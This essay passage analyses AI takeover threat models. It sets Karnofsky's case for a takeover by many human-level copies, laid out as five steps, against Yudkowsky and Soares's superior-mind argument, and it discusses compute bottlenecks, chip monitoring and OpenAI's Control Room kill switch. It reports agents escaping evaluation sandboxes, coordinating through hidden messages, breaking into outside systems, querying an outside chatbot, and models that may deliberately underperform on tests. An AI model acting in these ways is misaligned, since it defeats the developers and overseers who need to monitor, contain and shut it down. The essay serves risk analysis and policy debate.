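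Patel has argued that AI research resembles mathematics. In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he attributes AI's recent success in mathematics partly to its persistence in picking up easy results that people had missed, and expects the same in AI research. The compute bottleneck is a reason to be cautious about this comparison, because a computer can check a finished proof with little computing power, while testing whether a new training method works on a large model may require a large training run.

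The best recent evidence comes from a study that METR published in November 2026, based on confidential data from Anthropic and interviews with its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports the main finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI had caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

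This is good evidence that AI labour can speed up research considerably before a shortage of chips stops it. It isn't a test of what happens when the stock of chips is fixed, because training compute was still growing, even if its growth had not sped up. A doubling is also too small to distinguish between the cases that matter. Ten times as much labour would multiply research effort by 2.4 if σ is 0.7 and by 3.2 if σ is 1. The difference becomes large only when labour grows a hundredfold or more.

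The speed-up seems to have come mostly from AI helping with people's projects. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. People may therefore still have supplied much of the taste. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version because, McCandlish said, details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

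## Whether catastrophe requires a superior mind

Warnings about AI often describe a machine that outwits humanity. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, see the danger in a mind that makes moves people can't foresee. Karnofsky argues that AI systems no more able than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, much as a large enough army can win a war without cleverer generals.

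### An army of ordinary minds

Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes acknowledges the usual argument, in which a vastly more intelligent AI manipulates people and invents new weapons. He thinks people would be in trouble even without such an AI, for these reasons:

1. Developers will build AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. They will be able to run hundreds of millions of copies, which can earn money to pay for more copies and find cheaper ways to run them.
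3. The copies share an aim that involves taking power from people, and they work together.
4. They obtain servers and property that people can't easily shut down.
5. From there, they gather enough money, weapons and human allies to overpower everyone else.

People could have thought of each of these steps. The copies trade on financial markets, break into computers, make deals and blackmail officials, as people already do. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Such a population would be alarming even if none of its members were cleverer than we are.

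Karnofsky assumes the third step for the sake of argument and leaves the question of why AI systems would want power to later posts. The second step is not true yet. By 01.me's estimate, the world's AI chips could support about 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026, or one for every 700 people of working age. Karnofsky's several hundred million would be one for every 10 to 20. If the capacity to run agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in November 2026, it would grow from 6.8 million to 300 million in about two and a half years, provided that developers used all of the growth for more copies rather than better ones.

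Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few copies. Any AI that got free there could rent computers, earn money and multiply, a situation he describes with Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Suppose ten copies earned enough to double their number every month. After 20 months there would be about 10 million, more than all the world's AI chips could have supported in early 2026. Long before then, they would be bidding for chips against every AI company, which would be hard to miss. Recent agents also don't seem good at earning the money this growth would require, since none of those in the Bottleneck Labs test earned any.

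### Whether copies would share an aim

A human conspirator has to find people who agree, and any of them might go to the police. Copies of one model have the same parameters, so if training has given the model a dangerous aim, every copy may have it from the start. Their similarity also correlates their errors, which makes voting among them a poor way to catch mistakes, and it might make them unlikely to report one another.

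Identical parameters do not guarantee a common aim, however, because a model may behave badly only in certain situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes this "context-dependent" misalignment from the "pervasive" kind, where misalignment means that a model's aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. The report describes severe, undetected pervasive misalignment as very unlikely, but it rates the resulting harm as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, compared with "likely" for the context-dependent kind. Karnofsky's argument depends on something close to pervasive misalignment, because a few copies that misbehave in unusual circumstances would not form a large force with a common aim.

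Copies can have the same aim and still be rivals. If each wants control of the chips for itself, their aims conflict, like those of two heirs who both want the family house. They might form an alliance against people, but each would have reason to betray the others.

The third step is least certain when several companies have built different models. A common objection to Karnofsky is that these models would keep one another in check. He replies that a balance of power is no help if AI systems everywhere have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate against humans. That is a demanding condition. If only one company's model turned against people, and that company ran a fifth of the world's copies, the defenders could use the other four fifths and outnumber the attackers four to one. A much better mind might still win, but copies that relied on their numbers would have lost their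 main advantage.

### Coordination, bodies and secrecy

Coordination no longer looks like much of an obstacle. The thousand agents in the Fermat project organised themselves with little human help, and in July 2026, agents at OpenAI coordinated without permission. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, they got onto the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to leave each other messages. They seem to have been trying to solve the evaluation rather than to gain power, so the incident is evidence that they could coordinate, not that they had a dangerous aim.

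The copies also would not need bodies at first. They could pay people, most of whom would not know who they were working for, and Karnofsky expects companies and armies to put AI in charge of many robots and drones anyway. Maintaining their hardware would be harder, because electricity, cooling and replacement chips all depend on human workers. If the copies attacked before robots could take over this work, their servers would start to fail. They would have to wait until the economy was highly automated, or win in a way that kept most people at their jobs.

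Large numbers make secrecy harder. Suppose each copy that takes part in a plot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving it away. With a thousand copies, the plot has a 99.9 percent chance of staying secret. With 300 million, there would be about 300 leaks on average. (This assumes that the copies slip up independently. If they all behave alike, a monitor that misses one may miss them all.)

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that a few incidents would make the whole world give up a profitable technology. In his scenario, most copies behave well and do useful work until they have a real chance of winning, so for a long time there is little to discover. He compares this to a revolution, in which people can quickly go from obeying the government to fighting it once they see that others will join them.

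Recent incidents give him some support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The models weren't plotting anything, but a developer that can overlook a break-in for seven months, with the full record on its own computers, could also overlook something worse.

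A small number of copies might therefore escape notice for a while. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found it plausible that these agents could have started small "rogue deployments" (AI systems running without their developers' permission), but not that they could have made them robust. To grow from a small rogue deployment to Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, the AIs would have to stay hidden, or be tolerated, for years.

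### Moves that nobody foresees

Yudkowsky and Soares make the case for a superior mind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The chapter on the conflict itself has the title "We'd Lose", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*. Put as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If developers continue, they will build an AI that thinks much better than any person.
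2. They won't know how to give it the aims they want, and the aims it ends up with will leave no room for people.
3. It will be able to find strategies and technologies that people would not think of, and so cannot prepare for.
4. The need for equipment, helpers and experiments will slow it down but not stop it.

The conclusion is that people would lose, without any prediction of how. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a world champion can be almost certain of losing without being able to guess a single move, because anyone who could predict the champion's moves would play as well as the champion.

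The book includes a story in which a superintelligent AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, and people then turn to the AI for cures. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares are careful to present this as only one possibility. A flaw in the story would not refute the argument, since a better mind could presumably find a better plan, but this also makes the argument hard to test. In chess, both players start with equal forces and the rules fix what each move can do, whereas in a conflict with an AI, people would start with all the factories, armies and power stations, and nobody knows how much cleverness it would take to overcome that advantage. Lawfare's review lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

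### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a very fast or very clever mind would sometimes have to wait for experiments, but they argue in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that it could reduce the waiting. It may find the answer in old observations or think of a quicker test. It could also run many unreliable tests at once, or combine several experiments and separate the results afterwards. If it is unsure which of ten theories is true, it might be able to build a device that works under all ten. Engineers already do some of this with space probes, which they plan far more carefully than software because launches are so expensive.

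Human-level minds could do much of this. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with copies of Steve Jobs, Marie Curie and John von Neumann running 10,000 times faster than people. This is quantitative superiority at the level of the best human minds. Their main historical example, the Human Genome Project, was also the work of many human scientists, who finished two years ahead of a fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under a $3 billion budget. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods. Determined people can therefore speed up their experiments, but this project still took 13 years.

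They use Einstein as their example of a superior mind. They say that nobody tested general relativity on new data for eight years, until astronomers measured how the Sun bent starlight during the 1919 eclipse. They argue that careful thinkers did not need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

The eight years must be counted from 1911, since Einstein did not complete the theory until 1915. In 1911 he had predicted half the correct bending of starlight, so a successful eclipse expedition before 1915 would have seemed to prove him wrong. He corrected the prediction by thinking, before anybody had measured the effect. The episode is impressive evidence of what thought can do with old data, which Einstein had only because astronomers had spent decades tracking Mercury. It also shows that one of the best minds in history could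 be wrong by a factor of two with those data available.

Biology and engineering offer fewer opportunities of this kind. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, but using them to predict what a cell will do can take an impossible amount of calculation. In general, an exact quantum description of 300 particles that can each be in two states requires 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A better mind would find better shortcuts, as AlphaFold did for protein structures, but it would still have to test them in a laboratory.

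Computer security is different because a hacker can test an idea in seconds, and a successful attack gives access immediately. The UK AI Security Institute's network test showed that better thinking already gives an attacker one kind of power quite directly, at least when nobody is defending the network.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Some critics doubt that even a brilliant mind would gain much power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They expect it to be a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without taking control of it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, identifies the main disagreement as whether more capable systems will be more powerful. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume they will. Narayanan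 and Kapoor think this depends on the institutions, incentives and regulation that determine what a system is allowed to do.

Patel makes a related point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping must be among the most intelligent people alive, which is not what people mean by superintelligence. If it is skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain built an empire partly because it had many people like him.

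This comparison covers only the narrow range of human ability. Among professional basketball players, height may poorly predict who scores the most, but a team of six-year-olds would still lose every game to them. Similarly, we can infer little about a mind as far beyond presidents as an adult is beyond a child from the fact that presidents aren't the cleverest people in their countries. One reader who replied to Patel added that intelligence can be a major source of power even if charisma and ambition also matter.

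People may also hand over the authority themselves. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* predicts that the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China will weaken the barriers that normally slow the spread of a technology. A company that requires human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI normal. During a slow start, institutions would have time to adapt, but they could also become dependent on AI.

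Another objection is that a superior mind may not be superior at the relevant skills. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most activities take practice to do well, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most of them. In many cases no such data exist, so learning more from each example would not help. An AI trained mainly on mathematics and programming might then be excellent at hacking but mediocre at politics. It could still learn politics through practice, but only in public and at the pace of real negotiations and elections.

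Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. This is closer to Karnofsky's picture than to Yudkowsky and Soares's. The danger therefore remains even if greater intelligence doesn't lead to power, because many well-organised systems could acquire money and authority as large companies do, although this danger would develop more slowly and be easier to see.

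### Counting chips and measuring minds

If the danger comes from the number of copies, governments can monitor the chips that run them. A data centre with enough chips for millions of copies uses as much electricity as a city. Limiting chips also limits the number of copies, though this limit weakens over time. If the algorithms that run models improve threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same chips could run 27 times as many copies after three years.

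Developers can also switch copies off. In November 2026, OpenAI described Control Room, a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of being told to. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an identification number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone ends the job, Control Room refuses its further requests. If Control Room breaks down, all jobs stop. The system doesn't rely on the researcher's program for the job, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

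An incident in September had shown the need for a kill switch. A research model found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, and a monitor detected this within 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the job should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether to stop it.

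The delay matters more when there are more copies. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to 日本時事新聞, which cites the company's document *Managing frontier AI risk*. If each agent thinks at human speed, together they do 25,000 hours of thinking in two and a half hours, more than 12 years of work for one person. In 35 seconds they do 97 hours. But Control Room covers only OpenAI's research computers, so a halt order is most useful before copies obtain servers elsewhere, as they have in Karnofsky's fourth step.

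Shutting down the chips would stop a superior mind as quickly as it would stop many copies, but people may see no reason to order a shutdown if they don't recognise the mind's moves as dangerous. A superior mind might also need so few chips that limiting them would make little difference.

Quality is also harder to measure than quantity. A better training algorithm could produce a much more able model on chips that a developer already owns, and the data centre would look the same from outside. Developers have to test the model to learn how able it is, and the results can surprise even specialists, as GPT-6 Astra's success in the network test did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the chance that capabilities will change suddenly with scale. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company also said that a model may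 recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

Experts with unusual access can disagree about how capable a model is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

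Current safety depends heavily on such judgements. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training methods, and were not confident that its approach would have detected a higher risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues including Karnofsky, had rated a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

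Limited ability protects against both kinds of catastrophe, since even human-level copies would have to be good enough to earn money, avoid detection and keep a plan going for months. But this protection disappears as models improve, and the companies are trying to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban both unsupervised collections of powerful chips and research into more efficient AI methods. The chip ban would be much easier to enforce, because inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use, while a new algorithm may fit on a few pages.
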